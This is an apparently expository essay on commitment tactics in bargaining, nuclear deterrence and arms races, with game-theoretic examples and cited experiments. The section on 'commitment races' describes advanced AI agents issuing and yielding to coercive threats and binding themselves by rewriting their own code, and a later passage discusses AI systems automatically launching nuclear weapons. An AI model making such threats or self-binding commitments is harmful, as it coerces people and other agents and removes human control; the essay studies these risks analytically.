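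In this model, making a commitment also has a small cost. With the numbers above, trying to commit against an opponent who is also trying raises a negotiator's expected payoff by 4.5, so a cost below that will not deter either side. If commitments never failed, a negotiator facing a committed opponent would gain nothing by committing too, and even a tiny cost would deter it. Perfectly reliable commitments can therefore lead to an agreement that gives everything to one side, while slightly unreliable ones make conflict likely. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this result depends on the parties being able to try to commit only before the talks begin.

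Time changes the outcome if commitments wear off. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, let commitments lapse at random and allow uncommitted bargainers to commit again. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement when one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, returns to Schelling's idea that concessions are costly and lets the size of each demand determine how firmly it binds. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, but in other equilibria they delay and adjust their demands gradually.

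When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether commitments lead to inefficient outcomes. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies parties who announce, before a vote, the least they will accept. Under any majority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient. Under unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only when commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. This is probably because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, but any member can block a deal that needs unanimous consent.

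### Bargainers who might be immovable

A negotiator may also gain by pretending to be committed to a demand, if the other side can't rule out that the commitment is real. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model a negotiation in which there is a small chance that either party is irrational and will never change its demand. A rational party can then imitate an irrational one, which delays agreement.

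Suppose two negotiators are dividing 100, each demands 80, and the value of any deal shrinks by 1 per cent a day. Giving in today yields 20. Waiting a day loses about 0.2 but gains 60 if the other side gives in that day, so a negotiator breaks even by waiting if the chance of the other side giving in is about 1 in 300. In equilibrium, each rational party gives in at this rate, which makes waiting and giving in equally good for the other. Each expects only 20, which it could have had by giving in on the first day, and the other 60 is lost to delay.

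A can escape this position by asking for less. If A demands 70 and B still demands 80, each stands to gain only 50 by outlasting the other. B would get 30 by giving in now, so B loses about 0.3 by waiting a day, while A still loses about 0.2. Both are now willing to wait if the chance of giving in each day is 0.4 per cent for B and 0.6 per cent for A. Because a rational A would tend to give in sooner than a rational B, each day that A holds out is stronger evidence that A is immovable than the same delay is about B. B can foresee that A will be first to convince the other side, so B often gives in at the start. If each side thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is immovable, B gives in immediately about 78 per cent of the time, and A expects about 59 instead of 20.

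If the chance of immovability is one in a million, B gives in immediately 99 per cent of the time. This reasoning underlies Abreu and Gul's result that delay disappears as irrational bargainers become very rare. When there are many kinds of immovable bargainer, the rational parties' shares depend on their patience. Two equally patient parties get half each, and a party that loses value twice as fast as the other gets a third.

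Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the model in laboratory experiments that introduced obstinate types into the bargaining. Participants imitated these types, and the results broadly agreed with the theory. This supports the claim that people will pretend to be immovable when others might believe them. It is weaker evidence about real negotiations, where nobody tells the parties how common stubborn opponents are or what they demand.

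### Experiments with binding demands

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments that are certain to hold. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over €12 for 16 rounds, each time with a new partner. A proposer offered a division, and a responder set the smallest share they would accept. If the offer was smaller than that, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

The experiment had three versions. The first was an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer made an offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In the second, with one-sided commitment, the responder could announce a binding minimum before the offer. In the third, both players could bind themselves at the same time.

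If everyone cared only about money, the proposer would take all €12 in the ordinary game. A responder who could commit would demand €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 that he or she would get anyway. If both could commit, the prediction would be the same, assuming that proposers avoid steps that can only hurt them. Committing is such a step, because a proposer gains nothing by it and is safer waiting to see the responder's demand and then offering exactly that.

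Responders used their power mildly. Their binding demands averaged about €6.45, and no responder demanded €10. Proposers in the ordinary game were less restrained, and seven of them asked for €10 or more for themselves, 39 times in all. When both players could commit, nearly all eventually bound themselves to demanding €5 or €6.

By the last round, responders were earning roughly €2.30 to €2.40 more in the commitment versions than in the ordinary game. Agreement was also more likely, by about 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and 26 when both could. According to the paper's conclusion, responders earned more than their proposers when only responders could commit, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. These responders earned much more than those in the ordinary game, but did not gain the advantage over proposers that theory predicts.

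A dislike of unequal payoffs can't fully explain this, because it should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game just as much. Chlaß and Miettinen find two other explanations consistent with the results. People may treat a harsh commitment as an unkind act and be ready to punish it, or they may care how much freedom of choice each side has left.

The near-absence of breakdown is encouraging, but the players had an obvious way to avoid it. In Jena they could commit to any whole number of euros, including half the cash, which anyone can work out and recognise as fair. In the division of 100, by contrast, the only available commitment was to 80. A dispute over territory or wages may have no division that both sides see as half.

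*Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports another experiment, in which responders chose how firmly to bind themselves by announcing a minimum and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. A responder with a minimum of 6 and a penalty of 3 would still gain by accepting an offer of 5, so a proposer could take advantage by offering less than the minimum. Fewer than 40 per cent of responders set a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers offered more to those who did. Women and people averse to inequality were more likely to choose a partial commitment.

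One possible explanation is that responders wanted to leave room for agreement in case the proposer was also committed. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the minimum their proposer would accept, and found little support for it. Many people apparently pass up a commitment device that would benefit them, so a theory in which everyone makes the strongest commitment possible will overestimate both how often people use the tactic and how often it causes bargaining to break down.

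### Racing to commit

People are slow to bind themselves, and they often get out of commitments through the law, with the help of friends or by changing their minds. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, asked what would happen among advanced AI systems without these limits. An agent that judges every action only by its expected consequences gives in to a credible threat, however unfair, whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse. It also makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Each such agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

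The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment while still free to choose will adapt to it, even if the rival committed only a moment earlier. Thinking longer and studying others improves an agent's decision, but the agent may also discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. The agents would be better off as a group if they learned more first, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least.

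In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems both resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for a fair division, and they can give different results. Suppose the parties divide 100 but one of them can use at most 50. Nash's formula maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 33 for the party with the limit and 67 for the other. If each party has bound itself to the formula that favours it, together they demand about 117, and each regards the other as the bully. The even split that helped the students in Jena doesn't help parties that disagree about what a fair split is.

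One objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, which no person can do, and that its commitments might be easier for others to believe. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people, and reputation may matter less to them. The argument is a thought experiment, and Kokotajlo called its claims strong but weakly held. But he later added that the problem seemed to him among the most important to think about.

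*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a reply posted in April 2025, argued that there is no real hurry. An agent can refuse to look at others' commitments until it has thought carefully about its own. It can also use graduated penalties, so that a small clash does little damage. In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51. Both end with 47 per cent, so together they lose 6 per cent of the pie.

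The scheme protects agents only when their demands add up to only slightly more than the whole. By the same rule, two demands of 60 per cent would leave each side with 20 per cent, and two demands of 67 per cent or more would leave both with nothing. DiGiovanni gives a reason to expect larger conflicts between demands. When the parties' positions differ, several divisions may look fair, and the agents have no common knowledge of one another before they choose how to act.

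Within days of the April 2025 reply, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in it. An agent that has sworn never to yield could do better by making one exception, for opponents that bound themselves without knowing the exception existed. Yielding to them would avoid a damaging fight, and it could not have encouraged them to commit. But agents that commit blindly would then win, and the race to commit would start again. A commenter argued that refusing to yield does discourage such opponents, because it punishes whoever decided to become immovable. That works only if the decision-maker could foresee the refusal, and the two disagree about whether a hasty agent would.

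A different remedy is to let commitments change. *Open-minded updatelessness* addresses the worry that early AI systems, under pressure to commit, might adopt a fixed policy before they have conceived of some relevant possibilities. It proposes agents that reconsider their plan when they become aware of such a possibility. This would limit the damage from committing too early, but an opponent that can present its own threat as a new possibility may be able to talk the agent out of its commitment, much as the seller of the house could pay to get the buyer out of his bet.

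## Binding oneself to retaliate in deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to make the attacker suffer for it. Such a threat is hard to believe for the same reason as army A's threat to fight while its bridge still stood. Once the attack has happened, retaliation adds the losses of a war to those of the attack and may recover nothing. The problem is the same whether the threat concerns an invasion or the sabotage of a rival's AI project.

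The United States faced an extreme form of this problem after 1945. It wanted to protect allies around the world from communist attack, but the American public would not support an army large enough to match those of the Soviet Union and China. In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which even minor aggression against an ally could bring general nuclear war. According to *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025), a history of how states have tried to make such threats believable, Schelling and others objected that a Soviet attack on an ally would force an American president to choose between national suicide and giving up the ally. The Soviet Union might expect him to give up the ally. Schelling proposed leaving the president as little discretion as possible.

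### The price of backing down

Suppose a defender holds something worth v. If a challenger attacks, the defender can give up the prize and get 0, or it can fight. War costs it c and it wins with probability p, so fighting is worth pv − c. Now suppose the defender has publicly staked its reputation on fighting, so that backing down costs it a. It will fight if

pv − c > −a.

Let p = 0.5, v = 10 and c = 8. Fighting is then worth −3 to the defender, so without a penalty it would back down. With a penalty of a = 4, backing down is worth −4, so the defender would fight and its threat is credible. Any penalty above 3 has the same effect. The bound defender loses 3 instead of 0 if the challenger attacks anyway, but keeps a prize worth 10 if the challenger stays out. If the challenger would otherwise be certain to attack, the defender gains by binding itself as long as this lowers the chance of an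 attack to below 10 in 13, or about 77 per cent.

Suppose war also does the challenger harm worth 8, and that the challenger has the same even chance of winning. If it is sure that the defender will fight, it attacks only if it values the prize at more than 16. If it thinks there is only an even chance of a fight, it attacks whenever it values the prize at more than about 5.3. A challenger that values the prize at 10 therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of a fight is even, but not if it is sure of one. A challenger that values the prize at 18 attacks in either case.

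Political scientists call the penalty *a* an "audience cost", a term James Fearon introduced in 1994 for the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for backing down from a public threat. Creating such a penalty for oneself is called "tying hands".

### Tying hands compared with burning money

A state can also show resolve by burning money, which means spending money up front that it cannot recover whatever the challenger does, for example by mobilising troops. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared burning money with tying hands in a formal model. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then failing to respond to a challenge. Fearon noted as a puzzle that some leaders do bluff in practice.

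The comparison changes if leaders can create only small audience costs. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, using a model where the challenger does not know how much the defender values the prize. They call tying hands "burning bridges".

Suppose, in their model, that the defender is equally likely to be resolved, valuing the prize at 20, or unresolved, valuing it at 10. With the same costs and odds as before, a resolved defender would fight even without a penalty, because fighting is worth 2 to it, but an unresolved one would back down. The challenger's own value for the prize is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. A challenger certain to meet resistance therefore stays out 80 per cent of the time.

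A resolved defender can prove its resolve by burning money only if it burns so much that an unresolved defender would not copy it. An unresolved defender that passed as resolved would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping a prize worth 10, so the resolved defender must burn 8. The resolved defender ends with 8.4 on average. The unresolved one spends nothing, gives up the prize and gets 0. War breaks out only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that cannot be deterred.

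If the defender can instead create a penalty above 3, even an unresolved defender will fight, and the challenger can treat both kinds of defender alike. No defender ever incurs the penalty, but the risk of war doubles because unresolved defenders now fight the challengers that attack regardless, instead of giving in.

A penalty of at most 1 is too small to make an unresolved defender fight or to stop it from bluffing. Resolved and unresolved defenders both issue the threat, so the challenger learns nothing from it and attacks 73 per cent of the time. The defender fights back in half of those attacks.

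| How the defender signals | Its average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Burns money | 4.20 | 10% |
| Ties hands with a penalty above 3 | 11.90 | 20% |
| Ties hands with a penalty of at most 1 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Burns money by a rule fixed in advance | 8.15 | 10% |

With these numbers, a partial ability to tie hands can be worse than none. A defender that could create no penalty would get an average payoff of about 4.7. With a limit of 1 the average is 4.37, and with a limit of 2 it is 4.0, because unresolved defenders still bluff and lose more each time a challenger calls the bluff. The payoff jumps only once the penalty passes 3. Burning money beats a small penalty when resolved defenders are less common. If three in ten are resolved, burning money averages 2.52, compared with 1.75 for a penalty of at most 1.

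Tying hands makes war more likely in all but two of the cases that Sawada and colleagues examine. In one exception, every challenger can be deterred. In the other, most challengers would attack even a defender that was certain to fight, so an unresolved defender would rather give in than bind itself. A large enough penalty then only discourages it from bluffing, and war is exactly as likely as when the defender burns money.

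Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the size of the cost matters. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested four kinds of costly signal in the laboratory, including both of these, and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high.

### Binding the signal and leaving the response free

The last line of the table is Sawada and colleagues' own design. Before the defender knows how resolved it will be in a future crisis, it commits to a public rule for which costly action it will take if it turns out to be resolved and which if it does not. It remains free to fight or back down.

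The resolved defender gives up less because it no longer has to prevent imitation. In the example, it had to give up 8 because an unresolved defender could have copied any smaller sacrifice. If a rule already settles what each will do, their actions only need to look different. Suppose the smallest visible sacrifice is 0.1. A resolved defender makes it, an unresolved one does nothing, and the challenger learns exactly as much as before. War is no more likely, and the resolved defender keeps 7.9 of the 8.

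The rule can reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal, making mobilising a sign of weakness and doing nothing a sign of strength. If nine defenders in ten are resolved, having only the unresolved one mobilise, instead of the other nine, reduces the average cost from 0.09 to 0.01.

This works only if the rule holds when a government wants to break it. An unresolved defender could spend 0.1 and pass as resolved, which would be worth 7.9 to it. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could prevent this, and they point to existing schemes that link conditions to visible and costly measures, such as DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert level, and that the alert was using up large amounts of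 spare parts.

But DEFCON responds to the level of threat, while the proposed kind of rule would have to respond to how much the government cares about the prize, which officials can misreport and no instrument can measure. Sawada and colleagues describe the existing schemes as building blocks. They leave it to later research to study the case in which a government can alter its plan or interfere with the algorithm. They also find that tying hands is still better for the defender whenever it can create a large enough penalty. The choice therefore depends on how heavily audiences punish leaders who back down.

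### Evidence on audience costs

Audience costs are hard to observe because a leader who expects a heavy one will avoid incurring it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) recount in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that this problem led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. If few leaders in past crises suffered for backing down, that could mean that voters do not care or that leaders backed down only when they expected little punishment.

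Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the problem by running experiments in opinion surveys, where the researcher decides what the leader does. Respondents disapproved of hypothetical leaders who made threats and failed to follow through. They did so under a wide range of conditions, and their disapproval grew the further the leader escalated before backing down. Their reasons were the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence, much as the theory predicts.

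These experiments provide good evidence that a is above zero. But a must exceed c − pv for a threat to bind, and going to war also hurts leaders politically. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare this harm with a. They designed two large survey experiments to measure a president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

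Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that people may punish a leader for inconsistency and also for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. A leader incurs the belligerence cost by making the threat, whether or not he later fights, so it gives him no reason to fight. A survey that compares an empty threat with no threat at all counts both costs together, and so overstates how strongly the threat commits the leader to fight.

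Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases where the theory should have held most easily, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. They argue that leaders rarely make threats that leave no way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said, and they care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Authoritarian opponents do not seem to reason about a democratic leader's voters in the way the theory requires.

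The clearest ultimatum among Snyder and Borghard's cases came in the Suez crisis of 1956, which they use as an example of a democracy backing down without its public punishing the leader. They cite the Iran hostage crisis as a case in which the leader did suffer for backing down, though it is unclear whether voters objected to the broken threat or had wanted a tougher policy all along. They found no case in which a public that had opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

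The two explanations are easy to confuse, as an older crisis shows. In 1898, during Britain's confrontation with France over Fashoda on the Nile, Prime Minister Lord Salisbury published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence. Observers thought this had committed him to his position. But the British public was already furious with France, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm, so conceding might have been just as hard if he had published nothing.

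Leaders can also justify backing down from a threat. Snyder and Borghard cite survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2009) in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could attribute a change of course to new information. The Reagan administration could do so when it backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. A leader who makes a vague threat has even less to explain. In a 1970s study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found that warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a definite military response.

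A weakness of historical cases is that the leaders most afraid of punishment may never have bluffed. Snyder and Borghard reply that some leaders do fail to carry out threats, and that under the theory, threats bind leaders only if those leaders run a real risk of punishment. They also examined whether opponents who gave way in crises did so because they expected voters to hold the leader to the threat. They concluded that other explanations fit the Cuban missile crisis better, although it appears to fit the theory. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, had doubts about audience costs but were not persuaded by two recent studies presented as contradicting the theory.

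Sawada and colleagues likewise report that many studies find results consistent with audience costs, but that there is less evidence that the costs are usually large enough to commit a leader. If they are usually too small, many public threats are like the small penalties in the table, which produced the highest chance of war. Such a threat gives an unresolved leader something to lose by backing down, but it doesn't convince the challenger that the leader will fight.

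### Tripwire forces

A government can also make backing down harder by stationing its own soldiers in an attacker's path. Such a tripwire force is too small to win, but an attacker would have to kill or capture its members, which would draw their country into the war. The standard example is the American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have held the city against the Soviet army.

In *National Security Strategy*, a later set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) separates two effects of American troops in Europe. One is on the United States, where even a president who cared little for Europe would find it hard not to respond to the deaths of thousands of Americans. In the formula, those deaths raise a, and they count as a commitment if a rises above c − pv.

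Troops on the ground also affect the attacker, who might prefer to advance in steps too small to justify a war, which strategists call salami tactics. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local army, then a division to deal with border incidents, and finally cutting the road to West Berlin. At no step would the United States be sure that an invasion had begun. Slantchev compares the troops to a pane of plate glass, which nobody can break unnoticed, because an attacker can't get past them without using a force so large that its purpose is obvious.

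Reiter disputes that governments have used troops in this way. He argues that none of Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy sent soldiers to Europe to tie American hands, and that states that deploy small contingents abroad generally have other aims. He also thinks opponents often doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would provoke a demand for revenge.

His account of presidents' motives does not settle whether the troops deterred anyone. A Soviet general planning an attack on West Berlin had to consider how Americans would react to the deaths of their soldiers, whatever Truman had intended by keeping them there. The doubt about revenge is more damaging, because a tripwire works only if the public responds to casualties by demanding a wider war. It might instead ask why the soldiers were there and want the rest brought home. The absence of an attack on West Berlin does not show that the tripwire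 worked, since the Soviet Union may never have planned one or may have been afraid of American forces elsewhere. Slantchev thinks the method worked in Europe but not in other parts of the world.

Larger deployments are even harder to interpret. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its command in the eastern part of the alliance. Sawada and colleagues treat deployments like this as costly signals of resolve. The troops do cost money in peacetime, but they would also make it harder for NATO to back down if Russia attacked them, and they could do some of the fighting. If they deter an attack, it will be difficult to say which of these three effects was responsible.

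### Automatic retaliation

The surest way to keep a leader from backing down is to remove the leader's control over the decision. One method is to give that control to someone more willing to retaliate. Slantchev mentions that the French considered handing control of nuclear weapons to the military, and that there were serious proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe. The Germans could more credibly threaten to use them against an invading Soviet army than the Americans could.

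A machine could go further by removing the human decision to retaliate. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy humanity if anyone attacks Soviet territory. Nobody can switch it off, which makes the threat credible. But the Soviet government has not yet told the Americans about it, so the machine deters nobody, just as an army gains nothing by burning its bridge if the enemy doesn't know.

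Outside films, leaders have been more willing to claim automation than to adopt it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Americans that if fighting broke out over Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for nuclear retaliation that became known in the West as "Dead Hand". Reiter rejects many accounts' description of it as a doomsday machine that gave a computer the power to launch a nuclear war. He concludes that no state has tried to make its threats more credible by letting a computer start a war. He argues that governments avoid binding themselves this way because they want to be able to stay out of a war that would be a mistake.

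People may nevertheless believe an automated threat. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports an experiment on a confrontation between Russia and NATO. One group of participants read an ambiguous public threat by Vladimir Putin. A second group read an explicit nuclear threat that left the final decision to him. A third read that Russia's AI systems would automatically launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The ambiguous threat was the baseline, so that the comparison would not just measure the effect of making a public threat.

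Sawada and colleagues cite related work by the same researchers, published in 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*, as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment device. A real government would have to convince its opponent that the system was switched on, whereas participants in the experiment's automated group read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty on this point could weaken the threat. An opponent can photograph a missile silo but would have more trouble checking whether software still allowed a human to intervene.

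Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make people more afraid of a nuclear accident, and that fear is reasonable. A warning system has to be sensitive enough to catch a small or scattered attack, so it will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite re-entering the atmosphere. A human who receives the alarm can wait or ask for confirmation, but if the response is automatic, every false alarm that gets past the system's own checks starts a war. With a 1 per cent chance of such an error each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 40 per cent. The trigger in the experiment would be even more dangerous, because a state may deploy strike aircraft in a crisis without intending to attack.

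The United States faced a version of this problem when it kept nuclear bombers in the air during the Cold War. If the crews had orders to proceed to their targets unless recalled, a radio failure could start a war after the crisis had ended. Under the "fail-safe" procedure, they instead flew to waiting points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. A radio failure would then prevent an attack, but this weakened the threat somewhat, since an enemy that jammed the signal might also prevent retaliation.

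### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling had another answer for a state that could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war. It could instead threaten to do something that might lead to one. No leader would then have to choose suicide, because the war could start through an accident, a local commander's action, or a misunderstanding that nobody corrected in time. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Deliberately creating such a danger to make an opponent give way is known as brinkmanship.

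A small risk can be enough. Suppose a challenger would gain 10 if it went ahead safely and lose 100 in a disaster, and let r be the chance of disaster. Going ahead is worth

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r.

This is negative once r exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, so the challenger does better to stop. A defender therefore doesn't need to make war certain, or even likely.

The defender faces the same risk. Suppose it would also lose 100 in a disaster and 20 by conceding. If it expects the challenger to withdraw as long as no disaster occurs, it will prefer standing firm to conceding at any risk below 20 per cent. A risk of 15 per cent would then stop the challenger and be tolerable to the defender. But if the defender would lose only 5 by conceding, it would tolerate a risk of at most 5 per cent, which is too little to stop the challenger. The method favours the side with more at stake,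 provided both sides know which one that is.

They may not know, and each may then raise the risk a little further because it believes the other is about to give way. If every step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, twenty steps carry a chance of about 33 per cent, even if no single step looks reckless by itself. The outcome resembles that of two negotiators who have locked themselves into incompatible demands, except that here neither side has committed to anything beyond the next step.

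A state can reduce this danger by leaving its opponent a way to stop. Slantchev illustrates this with a simplified account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States chose between attacking Cuba and blockading it. An attack would have left the Soviet Union to choose between fighting and a humiliation that Slantchev ranks as worse for it than a limited war. With a blockade, the Soviet Union had to decide whether to run it, and could avoid war by holding back its ships. The Greek commander Xenophon similarly observed that an enemy who can retreat will do so when the fighting becomes hard. Slantchev notes that the Trojans in the *Iliad* forgot this when they tried to burn the ships of the Greeks besieging them.

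Scholars dispute whether states practise brinkmanship. Schelling interpreted the crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Taiwan Strait as examples of it. Reiter argues that governments never deliberately create a risk of accidental war, and that such wars have almost never happened since 1945. In two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, he finds no clear case in which fear of accidental escalation made an opponent give way, though Cuba is a partial exception. He concludes that even the major Cold War crises were much less dangerous than most people believe.

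The absence of an accidental war is only weak evidence for that conclusion. If there had been twenty crises, each with a 2 per cent chance of ending in accidental nuclear war, the chance of avoiding such a war in all of them would still have been about 67 per cent. Reiter also relies on government archives, which provide better evidence about whether leaders meant to create a risk than about risks that no leader intended or noticed, such as a fault in a warning system that never coincided with a crisis.

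## Mutual restraint through reciprocity and conditional commitments

An army that burns the bridge behind it gives up the option to retreat. A side that restricts itself in a race usually gives up the option to keep racing, hoping that the other side will then stop too. Whether the other side stops depends on what it would gain by racing alone.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives one side's payoff in two versions of the choice.

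| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where two sides choose between racing and restraint, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 that mutual restraint would give them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, much of the literature on this game is a search for conditions under which players would or should cooperate anyway.

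If side A visibly and irreversibly gives up its option to race, B's best response depends on the game. In the dilemma, B gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races, and A gets 0 instead of 1. In the assurance game, B gets 3 by racing and 4 by holding back, so it holds back, and both get 4.

Giving up the option to race is useful in the assurance game because two rivals who would both rather stop may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will stop. A side that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from holding back and 2 + p from racing, so it holds back only if p is at least two-thirds. Once A can't race, B can be sure that A will hold back, so B does better by holding back too.

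A side that would otherwise be certain to cheat can gain by making itself unable to. Suppose A has the dilemma payoffs and B has the assurance payoffs. A would race whatever B did, and B knows this, so both race and A gets 1. If A removes its option to race, B's reply depends only on B's own payoffs. B prefers to hold back when A does, so it holds back and A gets 3.

Rivals may disagree about which game they are in, because that depends on how each compares racing alone with joint restraint. Two AI developers could agree on every technical fact except how dangerous the next model would be, and the one that saw less danger might have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. They can't settle this by asking each other, because a developer that intends to race gains in either game if its rival holds back (5 instead of 1, or 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to claim that it would hold back too.

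A must therefore act on a guess about B's payoffs. Suppose A has the assurance payoffs, expects both to race if it does nothing, and thinks there is a chance q that B has the assurance payoffs too. Giving up the option to race has an expected payoff of 4q and doing nothing has a payoff of 2, so A should give up the option if q is above one half. If A's payoff from being left behind were −20 instead of 0, q would have to be above 11 in 12. A therefore needs to be more confident that B has the assurance payoffs before binding itself alone when being left behind is worse.

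### Restraint with every option open

Two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can both hold back without giving up any options if they face the same choice repeatedly. Each can hold back as long as the other does and race forever after the first breach, a strategy that game theorists call Grim.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a side gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. A δ of 0.9 may mean that it is slightly impatient, or that there is a one in ten chance that the relationship will end before the next round. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

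3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5.

The threat to race forever after a breach is credible without a commitment device, unlike a threat to retaliate in a deterrence crisis. After a breach, each side expects the other to race, so its best reply is to race too, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

The calculation assumes that each side learns of a breach before the next round. Suppose instead that a cheater collects 5 for k rounds before the other side responds. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ per round on average, with later rounds counting for less, and the condition becomes

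δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is six rounds, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

Being tolerable in this sense is a weak guarantee, because it assumes that each side is sure the other is playing Grim. If a side thinks the other might instead cheat in every round, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that the other is playing Grim is at least (1 − δᵏ)/(3δᵏ − 1). With δ = 0.9, the confidence each side needs rises quickly with the lag.

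| Rounds before the other side responds | δᵏ | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 79% |
| 7 | 0.48 | No confidence is enough |

A known final round also weakens restraint. Nobody can later punish a breach in the last round, so both sides race then. Since they will race in the last round anyway, neither gains by holding back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rivals who agree to hold back until a fixed date need another reason to keep the agreement, such as a relationship that continues afterwards.

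### What people do when the dilemma repeats

In theory, a repeated dilemma can sustain restraint, but mutual racing is always an equilibrium too. To see which outcome people reach, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; journal version 2018) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play again, so the chance of continuing served as δ. Most participants played many such games with different partners.

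Repetition had little effect on beginners and a large effect on experienced players. The table gives the survey's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a slightly milder dilemma than the one above. It is equivalent to a game in which a player who cheats while the other cooperates gets 4 instead of 5.

| Repeated game | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
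|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

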